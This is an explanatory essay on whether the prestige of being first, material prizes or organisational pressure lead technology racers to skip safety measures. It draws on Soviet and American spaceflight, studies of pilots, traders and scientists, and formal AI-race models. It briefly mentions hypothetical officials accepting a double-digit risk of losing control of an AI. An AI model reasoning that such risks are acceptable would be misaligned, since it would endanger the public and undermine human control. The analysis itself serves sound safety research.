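# Prestige, Racing and the Cutting of Safety Measures, from Spaceflight to AI

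## The claim, and what the words in it mean

In a technology race, companies, states or research teams each try to build something before a rival does. They can save time by skipping tests, safeguards or rules. The usual explanation is the size of the prize, such as a patent, a market or a weapon. Another explanation is prestige, the standing that comes from having been first. Both motives can lead to the same accident, but they require different remedies. In artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems, it is not obvious which motive is driving the race.

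Cullen O'Keefe made the case for prestige in a few sentences on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk post. He directs research at LawAI, an institute for law and AI, and earlier worked on law and policy at OpenAI (LawAI, *Cullen O'Keefe*). His post followed a podcast of 4 June 2024, *The Harrowing History of the Soviet Space Program with John Strausbaugh* (Harris and Strausbaugh, 2024), about Strausbaugh's popular history of Soviet spaceflight. Strausbaugh describes leaders and engineers who hastily put together a programme with little apparent concern for the cosmonauts, and contrasts them with a methodical and comparatively cautious NASA.

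O'Keefe took from the podcast that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to collect as many "firsts" as he could, mainly for prestige and propaganda. He granted that the space programme eventually brought larger benefits. For AI, he concluded that people may not need high material benefits as a reason to cut corners on safety, and may do it "just because of the prestige and glory of being first". The thread's example is the flight now known as Voskhod 1, for which the Soviets squeezed three men without spacesuits into a capsule originally meant for one. O'Keefe claims only that prestige can be enough, which a single good case would support, and leaves open how often it is enough. The evidence is limited to one interview about one book.

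One commenter replied that Khrushchev also had little to lose, since he presumably did not care much about a few cosmonauts' lives. O'Keefe conceded that he should have given this more thought. The objection is serious because a weak motive is enough when a leader has little to lose, and gambling with three other people's lives does not show that he would gamble with a city or with himself. Someone in the thread also asked for cases involving nuclear or biological weapons, as a closer analogy.

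Another reply was that Khrushchev and others may have expected leaders around the world to read victories in space as a costly signal of military strength, and they may have been right. A spaceflight would also have been a less aggressive way to send that signal than an openly military test such as Starfish Prime, the American nuclear explosion in space in 1962. If so, the Soviets did not pursue space firsts only for glory, and their case supports O'Keefe's claim less than it seems to.

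### Prestige and firsts

In ordinary speech, prestige is close to fame or respect. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist who applies game theory to international affairs, gives it a narrower meaning in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*. In his terms, a country has quality if it is accomplished, a reputation if the other members of its group think it is accomplished, and prestige if the members think that each of the others thinks so. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, also treats prestige as a matter of beliefs about other people's beliefs, and points out that a state can have prestige without the admired quality, so long as everyone believes that everyone else credits the state with it.

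Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is an example. The Soviets launched it in October 1957 with a simple radio transmitter, a battery that lasted three weeks and no scientific instruments. It was technically cruder than the satellite the Americans were preparing. But people around the world could pick up its signal on their own radios, and each listener knew that others were listening too.

A first is an achievement that people value because nobody has done it before, such as Yuri Gagarin's flight into space in April 1961. O'Neill explains that firsts suit prestige unusually well because success is clear-cut and public. An expedition either reaches the top of Everest or doesn't, whereas literacy rises by degrees, and nobody can be sure how far it must rise before the rest of the world notices. Barnhart adds that a prestigious feat has to be hard for others to match, dramatic enough to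 draw attention, and simple enough for a layman to understand.

Prestige is also scarce by nature. The more states share a trait, the less anyone admires a particular state for having it.

### What else a winner gets

Material benefits are the money, market share, military power or practical use that an actor gains from a technology. One example is the money a company earns from chatbot subscriptions.

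The strategic payoff is the part of the material benefits that gives one actor lasting power over a rival. A missile shield that made an enemy's nuclear weapons useless would give its owner such power. In AI, it might come from superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and warns that worry about this could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. The worry can have this effect even if it is mistaken and the strategic payoff never comes.

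The first-place premium is the difference between what the winner gets and what the runner-up gets, prestige included. In a patent race it is close to the whole prize, since the runner-up may get nothing. Economists have modelled such races for decades, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Stuart Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. The premium can be small even when the prize is large. If two companies can both sell a profitable product, finishing first may be worth little extra, and then neither has much reason to skip a safety check.

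### Racing, corner-cutting and reasoned risk

A race is a contest in which each actor believes that finishing before a rival is worth more than finishing later. The contest to land people on the Moon became a race in 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to it. The contest to launch a satellite in 1957 was not a race in this sense, because only the Soviet side was racing. Soviet engineers gave up a more sophisticated satellite for one they could build in a month, to beat the Americans, while President Eisenhower declined to fund his own satellite programme well enough to be sure of coming first.

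Some writers include a loss of safety in the definition of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), treats racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. That suits an argument against racing, but it would make every race unsafe by definition. Whether racers cut corners, and for what reward, is better left as a question of fact.

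Safety corner-cutting means knowingly dropping, shortening or overriding a safety measure that the actor's own experts or rules call for. A mild example comes from the American response to Sputnik. The Secretary of State thought one delay to the Vanguard satellite had already made the country a laughing-stock. Eisenhower made it known that he would not tolerate another, although scientists warned of possible technical problems. The rocket launched on schedule on 6 December 1957 and exploded two seconds later. Nobody was aboard, so the losses were limited to the rocket and much of the prestige that the hurry was meant to save.

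A programme cuts corners when someone inside it has called for a safety measure and someone else, knowing this, goes ahead without it. Accepting a known and reasoned risk is different. Every crewed launch carries some chance of death, and a programme that estimates that chance, takes the precautions its engineers ask for and then flies with a crew that knows the odds has not cut corners.

A weakness of this definition is that it measures conduct against the actor's own standards. An organisation with lax rules, or with no experts willing to object, can therefore run an enormous risk without cutting corners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes hypothetical officials who tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. If they followed their own rules in reaching that decision, it would not count as corner-cutting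 under this definition, even though it would be far more serious than the Vanguard launch.

### Why the motives are hard to tell apart

Economists typically assume that people in an innovation race want the winner's profits, and scholars of arms races have focused almost entirely on security. Both tend to leave out prestige, partly because it is seldom the only motive. People admire power, so a nuclear arsenal or a new kind of battleship may make a state both safer and more respected, and the purchase looks the same whichever the leader wanted.

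Prestige is clearest as a motive when the hardware is of little use. Barnhart mentions fifteenth-century cannons too large for armies to take with them, and navies that own a single aircraft carrier, sometimes an inoperable one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, wrote in April 1961 that major achievements in space added to national prestige even where their scientific, commercial or military value might be marginal. Spaceflight is therefore a useful case for studying prestige. AI is a much harder case, because a company that skips a test may want to win the market, gain prestige or both, and an observer cannot tell which from the skipped test.

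Even Sputnik, a civilian satellite built for prestige and science, also demonstrated technology for intercontinental nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank (FPRI 2025).

Prestige can also be a means to power. In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, O'Neill (2006) includes perceived power within the group in the definition of prestige. O'Neill finds that prestige matters strategically when an actor needs support from others who prefer to join the side most are joining. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, similarly reasoned that countries would align with the one they believed to be the leader.

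The record Barnhart assembles only partly supports the reply about military signals. American officials learned little about Soviet arms from Sputnik. The Soviets had announced a long-range missile 38 days earlier, which drew much less attention abroad, and Eisenhower said that the satellite posed no additional threat. Onlookers were easier to impress. In 1960 more than half of the Europeans in an American government survey expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in science within ten years. In France support for neutrality rose from 39% to 57% in the year to October 1958, but the French Republic also collapsed and was refounded that year, so the rise is hard to attribute to Sputnik. The satellite may well have worked as a signal to onlookers, but it mainly gave them an impression of scientific leadership, which is a form of prestige even when a political leader hopes to use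 it to win allies.

A further motive fits neither heading. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who believe their rivals are less careful than they are, and so see finishing first as a way to prevent a disaster. The paper calls the value they place on this a "saviour premium". It cites the argument of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that his firm must be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. Someone who reasons like this may hurry without wanting money or applause, but the belief is also very convenient for anyone who does want them.

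### Three tests of motive

Since the act alone does not reveal the motive, it helps to ask what the actor would have done in other circumstances.

The secrecy test is whether the actor would have taken the risk if the achievement had to stay secret. A feat that nobody hears of may make a state safer, but it earns no prestige. In the 1950s the CIA was secretly directing work on reconnaissance satellites, which the American government wanted despite the secrecy because they might warn of a Soviet attack. It is hard to imagine the same government hurrying the Vanguard launch if the launch had been secret.

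The test applies to the achievement, not to the work behind it. The Soviets publicised their successes and hid their failures. Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* quotes the Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov as saying that secrecy at first kept others from overtaking the Soviets, and later kept people from knowing that others had. Such secrecy protects prestige. A need for publicity does not always indicate a pursuit of glory, and much depends on who the audience was. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and a company that raises money on the strength of a record result needs investors to hear of it.

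The rival test is whether the actor would have taken the risk if no rival were close. It does little to separate people who want glory from people who want the market, since both can slow down when nobody is near. It is better at identifying people who would have cut the corner anyway, because a date was fixed or because managers did not want to hear about a problem. How near the rival is, and whether it is ahead or behind, may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect described in its title. "Close" can also mean close in rank. Barnhart expects prestige races only between states of similar rank, while fear can set very unequal states against each other, as with the United States and Iran.

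The second-place test is whether the actor would have taken the risk if coming second brought the same rewards. If not, the actor took the risk for the extra reward of coming first, which may have been glory, money or power. The secrecy test is needed to help determine which. Kennedy came close to answering the second-place question for the Moon programme in a 1962 meeting, when he told the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation that only getting there ahead of the Soviets justified the expense, and that he was "not that interested in space". He was talking about money, however, and a president's willingness to overspend to be first does not show that he would also endanger a crew.

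Nobody can rerun history with one condition changed, so the answers have to come from private records, from what an actor chose to publish or hide, and from what happened when a rival fell behind or the reward changed. These answers will often be only probable.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one motive may not work on another. If racers cut safety measures to make money, an agreement to share the profits would make finishing first less lucrative and so reduce the reason to hurry. It would not reduce the prestige of being first, which is much harder to share because it depends on standing out from the others. Neither sharing profits nor sharing prestige would do much to help an organisation that ignores its own engineers whenever a deadline is near.

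There are three main views of why people cut corners. The glory view is that the prestige of being first is enough motive, even when the material benefits are small. The prize-and-position view is that people cut corners when winning brings a large material or strategic reward and a rival is close enough to take it from them. The organisational view is that, whether or not anyone is racing, people cut corners because of schedule pressure (pressure to meet a date set for reasons other than technical readiness) and because their institutions silence doubt.

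## The view that the glory of being first is motive enough

The case for the glory view begins with the fact that only one rival can be first to develop a technology, even if several share the profits. A rival that finishes a month later gets nearly all the practical use but very little of the glory, so someone who wants glory has a reason to hurry even when nothing else is scarce.

A small calculation makes the argument more exact. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises an actor's chance of finishing first by *a* and the chance of an accident by *b*. Let *M* stand for the extra material benefits of finishing first, *P* for the extra prestige, and *L* for what the actor would lose in an accident. An actor who cares only about these things gains by skipping the test whenever

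*a* × (*M* + *P*) > *b* × *L*

If the rivals share the material benefits equally, *M* is zero, but the left side stays positive as long as the winner gets any prestige. Suppose skipping the test adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 5 to the chance of an accident. Skipping it is then worthwhile if the prestige is worth more than a quarter of the possible loss.

*L* is the loss to the person who decides, which may be far smaller than the loss to the crew. The objection that Khrushchev had little to lose therefore does not quite refute O'Keefe, but it does mean that anyone who calls prestige "enough" needs to say how large a risk it is enough for and who bears that risk.

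First places are also less scarce than they look, because there can be any number of races. A government that has lost one race can try to persuade the world that the next one matters more. After the Soviets had launched the first satellite, the first person in space and the first three-person crew, the Americans could still look for a first of their own.

### States that pay to be admired

Many scholars of world politics think that governments spend heavily on status, meaning their rank among other states. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady borrows the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption, in which people buy something partly because others can see that it is expensive. On this account, a government may prefer a costly project to a cheaper one that would do the same job, because the expense is part of what impresses others. This fits well with O'Neill's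 definition of prestige, since if everyone has to believe that everyone else is impressed, a government does best with a project that nobody can overlook.

Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon apply a similar idea to the Apollo programme in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018). They compare it with the voyages of Zheng He, the admiral who led the Chinese emperor's enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. In both cases, they argue, a leading power spent lavishly on symbols to defend its place at the top of an international order. This supports the view that Apollo was about rank. It is weaker support for the view that the United States wanted rank for its own sake, since a state at the top of an order also gets its way more often.

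President Kennedy's own words are the most direct evidence about Apollo. On 20 April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin's flight and in the week that an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed, he sent a memo to his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson. He asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, and whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The other questions were about cost, rocket fuels and whether people were working around the clock. Kennedy was looking for a contest that his country could win, and he did not ask what a Moon landing would be good for. Someone who wanted a first and did not much mind which would choose in this way.

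Kennedy still held this view on 21 November 1962, in the recorded meeting where he said that he was not that interested in space. James Webb, the head of NASA, resisted calling the Moon landing the agency's top priority because he wanted the United States to lead in space generally, including in science. Kennedy answered that reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time". He also said that the Soviets had made the contest "a test of the system", so he may have wanted the landing to prove American strength as well as to win glory.

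The memo and the recording show how badly Kennedy wanted to win. Neither shows that this desire led anyone to drop a safety measure or contributed to the failures behind the Apollo fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts.

Historians have trouble isolating the desire for prestige in cases like these, because leaders who want standing usually want security and re-election too, and historians cannot remove those other motives to see whether a leader would still have acted. Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, noted that decades of research on status and conflict had produced divergent findings and little evidence that one causes the other. Researchers who study individuals can sometimes come close to separating the motives.

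### Risks that people take for rank alone

The most striking evidence comes from the German air force in the Second World War. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) followed 5,081 daytime fighter pilots from September 1939 to April 1945. Each had claimed at least one victory, meaning an enemy aircraft shot down. About four-fifths dropped out of the records before the war ended, mostly because they had died or could no longer fly.

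The German armed forces' daily bulletin, carried on the radio and in newspapers, occasionally named a soldier for an outstanding feat. Only about 1,200 of the 18 million men who served received this honour, and 60 of them were fighter pilots.

Ager and colleagues studied how such an honour affected men who used to fly in the pilot's squadron. Those still flying with him faced the same weather and enemies, so a good month for him might have been an eventful one for them even without the honour. His former comrades were often hundreds of miles away, so they were less likely to share those conditions.

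Pilots who at some point saw a former comrade honoured normally averaged 0.7 victories a month, with a 2.7% chance of death. In the month of the honour, they averaged 1.4 victories and their chance of death was over 4.1%.

Walter Schuck is an extreme example. He had not flown with Franz Doerr for 20 months when the bulletin named Doerr in June 1944. Schuck had shot down 8, 11 and 10 aircraft in the three months before, and in June he shot down 30.

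Because honours might have come in months of heavy fighting, when everyone scored more and died more, the researchers checked their result in two ways. They controlled for the month, the front, the squadron, the type of aircraft and the pilot's own record, and still found a 75% higher risk of dropping out of the records when a former comrade received an honour. They also matched 72 of 85 honours with pilots who had done about as well but whom the bulletin had passed over, and compared the two sets of former comrades. After an honour, the former comrades' risk of dropping out was about 2.1 times what the comparison implied, and they scored nearly half a victory more each month.

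Most of the pilots gained little from this and faced a much higher risk. The best fifth scored about one more victory a month, with no statistically clear rise in losses. The other four-fifths gained only about a quarter of a victory a month, while their risk of dropping out rose by 164%.

Part of the change came from extra combat flying. The researchers had flight logs for 71 pilots, 14 of whom had a former comrade honoured during the period the logs cover. Combat missions rose from 50% to 60% of these men's flights before the honour to more than 75% just afterwards, though 14 men is a very small sample. The main records suggest that pilots also took bigger risks in the air. For each day on which a pilot scored, the risk of being lost rose by over five percentage points.

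Most of this is not safety corner-cutting, since fighting was the pilots' job and pressing an attack broke no rule. But pilots could ignore safety warnings. In 1943 the pilot Heinz Knoke had his damaged aircraft refuelled and took off to attack American bombers, despite an inspector's warnings about a broken spar, one of the main beams of the airframe. He destroyed one bomber and crash-landed. Nothing links that flight to a comrade's honour, so it shows only that a pilot was free to take such a risk.

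The pilots did have some material reasons to score, since promotion and leave may have depended on a man's standing in the air force as a whole. But an honour for a stranger changed that standing just as much as an honour for an old comrade did. In months when the bulletin named any pilot, the risk of dropping out rose by about 16% to 22%. Ager and colleagues separated this general rise from the additional reaction to a former comrade's honour, which was several times larger. This additional reaction is a response to rank alone, or as close to one as researchers are likely to find outside a laboratory.

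It is less certain whether the pilots wanted to rank highly in others' eyes or in their own. If they had cared most about the opinion of mutual acquaintances, they should have reacted more strongly when many of the men they knew also knew the honoured pilot, but they reacted less strongly. Ager and colleagues conclude that the main cause was private rivalry, although they cannot fully exclude concern about reputation. Private rivalry is part of what people ordinarily mean by glory, but it is not prestige in the strict sense, which requires an audience.

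*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports a similar effect in finance. In investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students, a ranking alone led professionals who were behind to take more risk. Students took more risk only in tournaments, where money depended on rank.

In an earlier version of the work, with 204 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) kept the rankings anonymous, and the professionals who had fallen behind took the highest risks. Rank alone was again the reward, since attaching money to it did not raise risk-taking any further. The paper attributes the effect to a wish for a positive self-image.

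The difference between the professionals and the students matters for the glory view because a motive that is enough for a trader may do nothing for somebody else. Finance may attract people who care about rank, or it may teach people to care about it. Heads of large technology projects are perhaps more like the traders, since few people reach such posts without competing for them, but that is a guess.

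Both sets of findings complicate the secrecy test, which assumes that a feat nobody hears of is worthless to someone who wants glory. A pilot who overtakes an old comrade, or a trader who climbs an anonymous ranking, enjoys some of the reward even if nobody else knows. Someone who would take the same risk in secret may therefore want power or money, or may just want to have won.

### Cheating for a rank that pays nothing

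A person can also rise in a ranking by holding a rival back. During the Battle of Britain, the pilots Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had nearly the same number of victories. When Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings, Mölders would go only if Galland was grounded for as long. Göring agreed and, to keep the contest fair, grounded one of his best pilots during a decisive battle.

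In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) tested how far people would go for a rank that carried no money. In 44 sessions at two French universities, 585 students decoded numbers into letters, a task picked for its dullness. They worked in groups of three, which were reshuffled for each of ten rounds. Every student was paid one euro a round regardless of output, and could read a magazine instead of working.

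Ranking first earned the students no extra money, but showing them how they ranked raised their average output from 23.2 to 28.8 units a round. The researchers then let some groups pay to lower one another's scores and others pay to inflate their own, at five cents a point out of the student's wage.

About 35% of the students paid for sabotage at least once in the ten rounds that allowed it, and the same share paid at least once to inflate their own scores. When the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst, 51% paid for sabotage and 41% for a higher score. The shares in any single round were much lower, between about 7% and 15%. Without the medals and hats, students who paid for sabotage gave up a fifth of the round's wage on average, and those who inflated their scores gave up 28%.

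Students who sabotaged others targeted the person ranked directly above them, and students bought more points when they were tied with someone. This suggests that they cared more about their rank than about doing harm. Some of the sabotage was revenge, however. Students who had lost points in one round were more willing to take points from others in the next, even though the groups had changed and nobody knew who the saboteur had been.

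The chance to sabotage also undid much of the ranking's benefit. Average output fell to 25.5 units even before the deductions, and students who never sabotaged anyone also worked less hard.

In this experiment, too, rank was the only reward, and cheating cost the students money. The students also had an audience, because the members of each new group could see how often a student had come first or last. In this respect the experiment is closer to a test of prestige in the strict sense than the study of pilots is.

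The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether people will put others in danger. The stakes were a few cents, nobody could catch a saboteur, and the victims lost no money. Depending on the version, about half to two-thirds of the students who could have paid never did. Someone who will spend 20 cents to move up a place may still refuse to skip a test that protects a crew.

### Haste in the race for scientific credit

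Scientific research resembles a technology race more closely, because teams may spend months or years on the same problem and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its discoverer rewarded "hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much competition encourages such work in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

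In a simple model, a researcher who keeps working on a project improves it, but every extra month gives a rival another chance to publish first. Solving an important problem brings more acclaim, so important problems attract more rivals. The model therefore predicts that researchers will hurry most, and do their worst work, on the most important problems.

The field suits such a test because a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds objective scores for how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what researchers could have known beforehand about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

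Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to the promising proteins. They finished these roughly two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large drop. The same researcher also tended to do worse work on promising proteins than on others, so the result does not come only from careless people choosing the promising ones.

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that work to fill gaps in the archive. These groups have less reason to care about being first, and only about a fifth of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of everyone else's. The quality of their structures also fell as the promise of the protein rose, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes, which Hill and Stein attribute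 to competition, is 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months in time.

An experiment by Hill and Stein supports this reading. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had early results for a project. Those who read that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The biologists who imagined a rival also planned fewer checks, such as repeating the key experiments, though this difference was less clear-cut.

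This is quite close in form to cutting safety measures, since researchers plan to skip checks they would otherwise have made. The damage is mostly waste. A poor structure can be useless for designing drugs, and improving it usually takes a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that since 1971 researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion improving structures that were poor because of racing.

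The reward, however, includes much more than glory. Scientific credit leads to grants, promotion and prizes, and a young researcher who loses a race may lose a career. Hill and Stein measure the reward in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). They found 1,611 races in which competing teams had each submitted the same structure to the archive before a rival's became public. Since the research was almost finished by then, the difference between the winners' and losers' later outcomes is a fair measure of the benefit of finishing first.

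The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. The losers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the rewards were far from winner-takes-all. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

The evidence from science strongly supports only half of the glory view. It shows that skilled professionals do hastier work because someone else might be first, but it cannot show that they would do so for credit that brought no job or funding.

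### Prestige that nobody grants

A different objection is that prestige of this kind hardly exists. In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Mercer (2017) argues that most policymakers and scholars are wrong to think that prestige gives a state authority. In his account, leaders feel proud or ashamed of their state and take that feeling as evidence of how others see it, instead of finding out what other governments think. They also have political and psychological reasons to explain another state's impressive acts in ways that earn it no prestige. Each government therefore believes it has prestige that the others do not grant it. Mercer supports this with evidence from the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 and concludes that states should avoid costly policies meant to raise their prestige.

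If that is right, a leader who risks a crew to impress the world will not get the prestige in return. The leader may still take the risk, because people act on the rewards they expect, and they can expect far too much.

In their work on lost races, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what would happen if a competitor published first. On average, the biologists expected the losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, when the real gap was 21%. They put the chance of losing such a race between submission and publication at 27%, when in the archive it was 3%. The survey did not test whether these fears made anyone hurry. But in the experiment with imaginary projects, reading about a probable rival led people to cut six months from their plans, so exaggerated fears could well make scientists hurry.

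Leaders may be even slower to learn than scientists, since a biologist can at least count citations. A leader who judges the country's prestige by personal pride will feel rewarded as soon as the rocket flies, and may never discover that foreign governments were unimpressed. Mercer's account of why prestige is an illusion therefore also helps explain why people keep pursuing it. It also fits the study of pilots, in which the wish to catch up with an old comrade did not seem to depend much on who else was watching.

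Beaumont's *Rational Illusions* (2025) studies the same war and looks more closely at the politics. Governments and their opponents have their own everyday theories of what gives a country status, and Beaumont investigates these theories themselves because the true ranking of states is hard to establish. Beaumont finds that domestic arguments over what status consists of can shape what a government does. A mistaken theory of prestige can therefore influence policy if enough people in the capital believe it.

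Mercer's claim is also too strong if it means that foreigners never grant prestige. The American survey of European opinion in 1960 suggests that Soviet firsts impressed people abroad. But the survey polled the public, and Mercer's argument is about policymakers, who have more reason to discount a rival's success.

The reply to Mercer does weaken the glory view in another respect. If the most reliable admirers of a first are the leader's own citizens and colleagues, who share the pride, a leader may pursue it largely to please them. Their approval can keep a politician in office, and a politician who takes a risk for that reason is not acting for glory alone.

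## The view that the prize and the position in the race decide

Much of the case for the prize-and-position view rests on mathematical models of technology races built by economists and political scientists. These models help show when a sensible person would choose to be careless and how large the reward would have to be, but they are not evidence of what anyone has done.

### Trading safety for speed

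Much of this work builds on a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, meaning its skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

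The higher the maximum µ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping a few precautions, but if it is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

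Enmity represents the first-place premium here because it measures what a team loses by coming second. That loss could be of profit, security or fame, so the model gives no way to distinguish the glory view from the prize-and-position view. It does show what follows from a premium of a given size.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in each of three settings, which differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

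In the no-information setting, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

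safety level = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore means less safety, and a greater role for skill means more.

In the private-information setting, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones, which can take precautions and stay competitive. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

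In the public-information setting, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader is too careful, the second team can overtake it by being less careful. Overtaking stops being worthwhile for the second team once the leader's safety level falls to the gap between their capabilities divided by *e*. The precautions the leader can take therefore range from almost none when it is barely ahead to all of them when it is far ahead.

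The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information does harm because it can give a team a reason to drop precautions. A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether dropping a precaution would help it win. Once it knows its own capability, it may learn that it is weak and has to take risks to win, and once it knows everyone's, it may learn that a rival is close behind.

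There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot (high µ), more teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. For two teams with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the risk is 42% if every team knows all the capabilities and 56% if each team knows only its own.

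The model is also partly compatible with the glory view. As µ approaches 0, winning depends almost entirely on risk-taking, and the teams drop all their precautions even if enmity is small. Modest prestige could then have the same effect as a large market.

### Luck, laggards and close rivals

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a model of a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Under most conditions, more decisive races are more dangerous because a state gains more by skipping a precaution.

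The main historical example for this view is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would bring a bomb much closer, and physicists in several countries kept publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to hide their work, and the government put much more money into building the bomb. By then the United States was also at war, so the greater decisiveness of effort is not the only possible explanation.

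Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In less decisive races it is safer, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information does not apply to every race.

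Ignorance of a rival's position can also start a race. In October 1957 Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, when the United States had 40.

Companies may also hide their progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down or pause so that safety research can keep up. If a firm can keep its newest capabilities secret for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking off a shared slowdown more tempting.

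A trailing state's behavior depends on what it could do with the technology it already has. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. The most powerful version it can build is also the one it understands least, and so the most likely to cause a disaster for both states.

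If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, it deploys early, because waiting would probably mean losing. In that case the danger falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A rival that has drawn level may therefore be more cautious than one still some way behind, which complicates the idea that a close rival makes people careless.

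Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one numerical example, both states do not deploy a version they do not fully understand when its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%. If engineers reduce that chance to below about 17%, both states deploy such versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises because the increase in deployments outweighs the lower risk of each one.

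### The number of rivals and the size of the prize

Even a small prize can make people reckless. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more competitive but may cause a catastrophe for everyone, and the risk depends on the least careful player. A player who is more careful than the others therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. As a result, all players end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict these can be.

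In Polborn's example, the risk rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth a tenth of what each would lose in a catastrophe. If a player with a 10% stronger technology wins about 57% of the time, the risk of catastrophe is about 7% in the safest equilibrium. If the same advantage wins about 95% of the time, the risk is about 42%. The risk is similar, about 43%, when the prize is worth only a hundredth of the loss but a 1% advantage is enough to win about 95% of the time.

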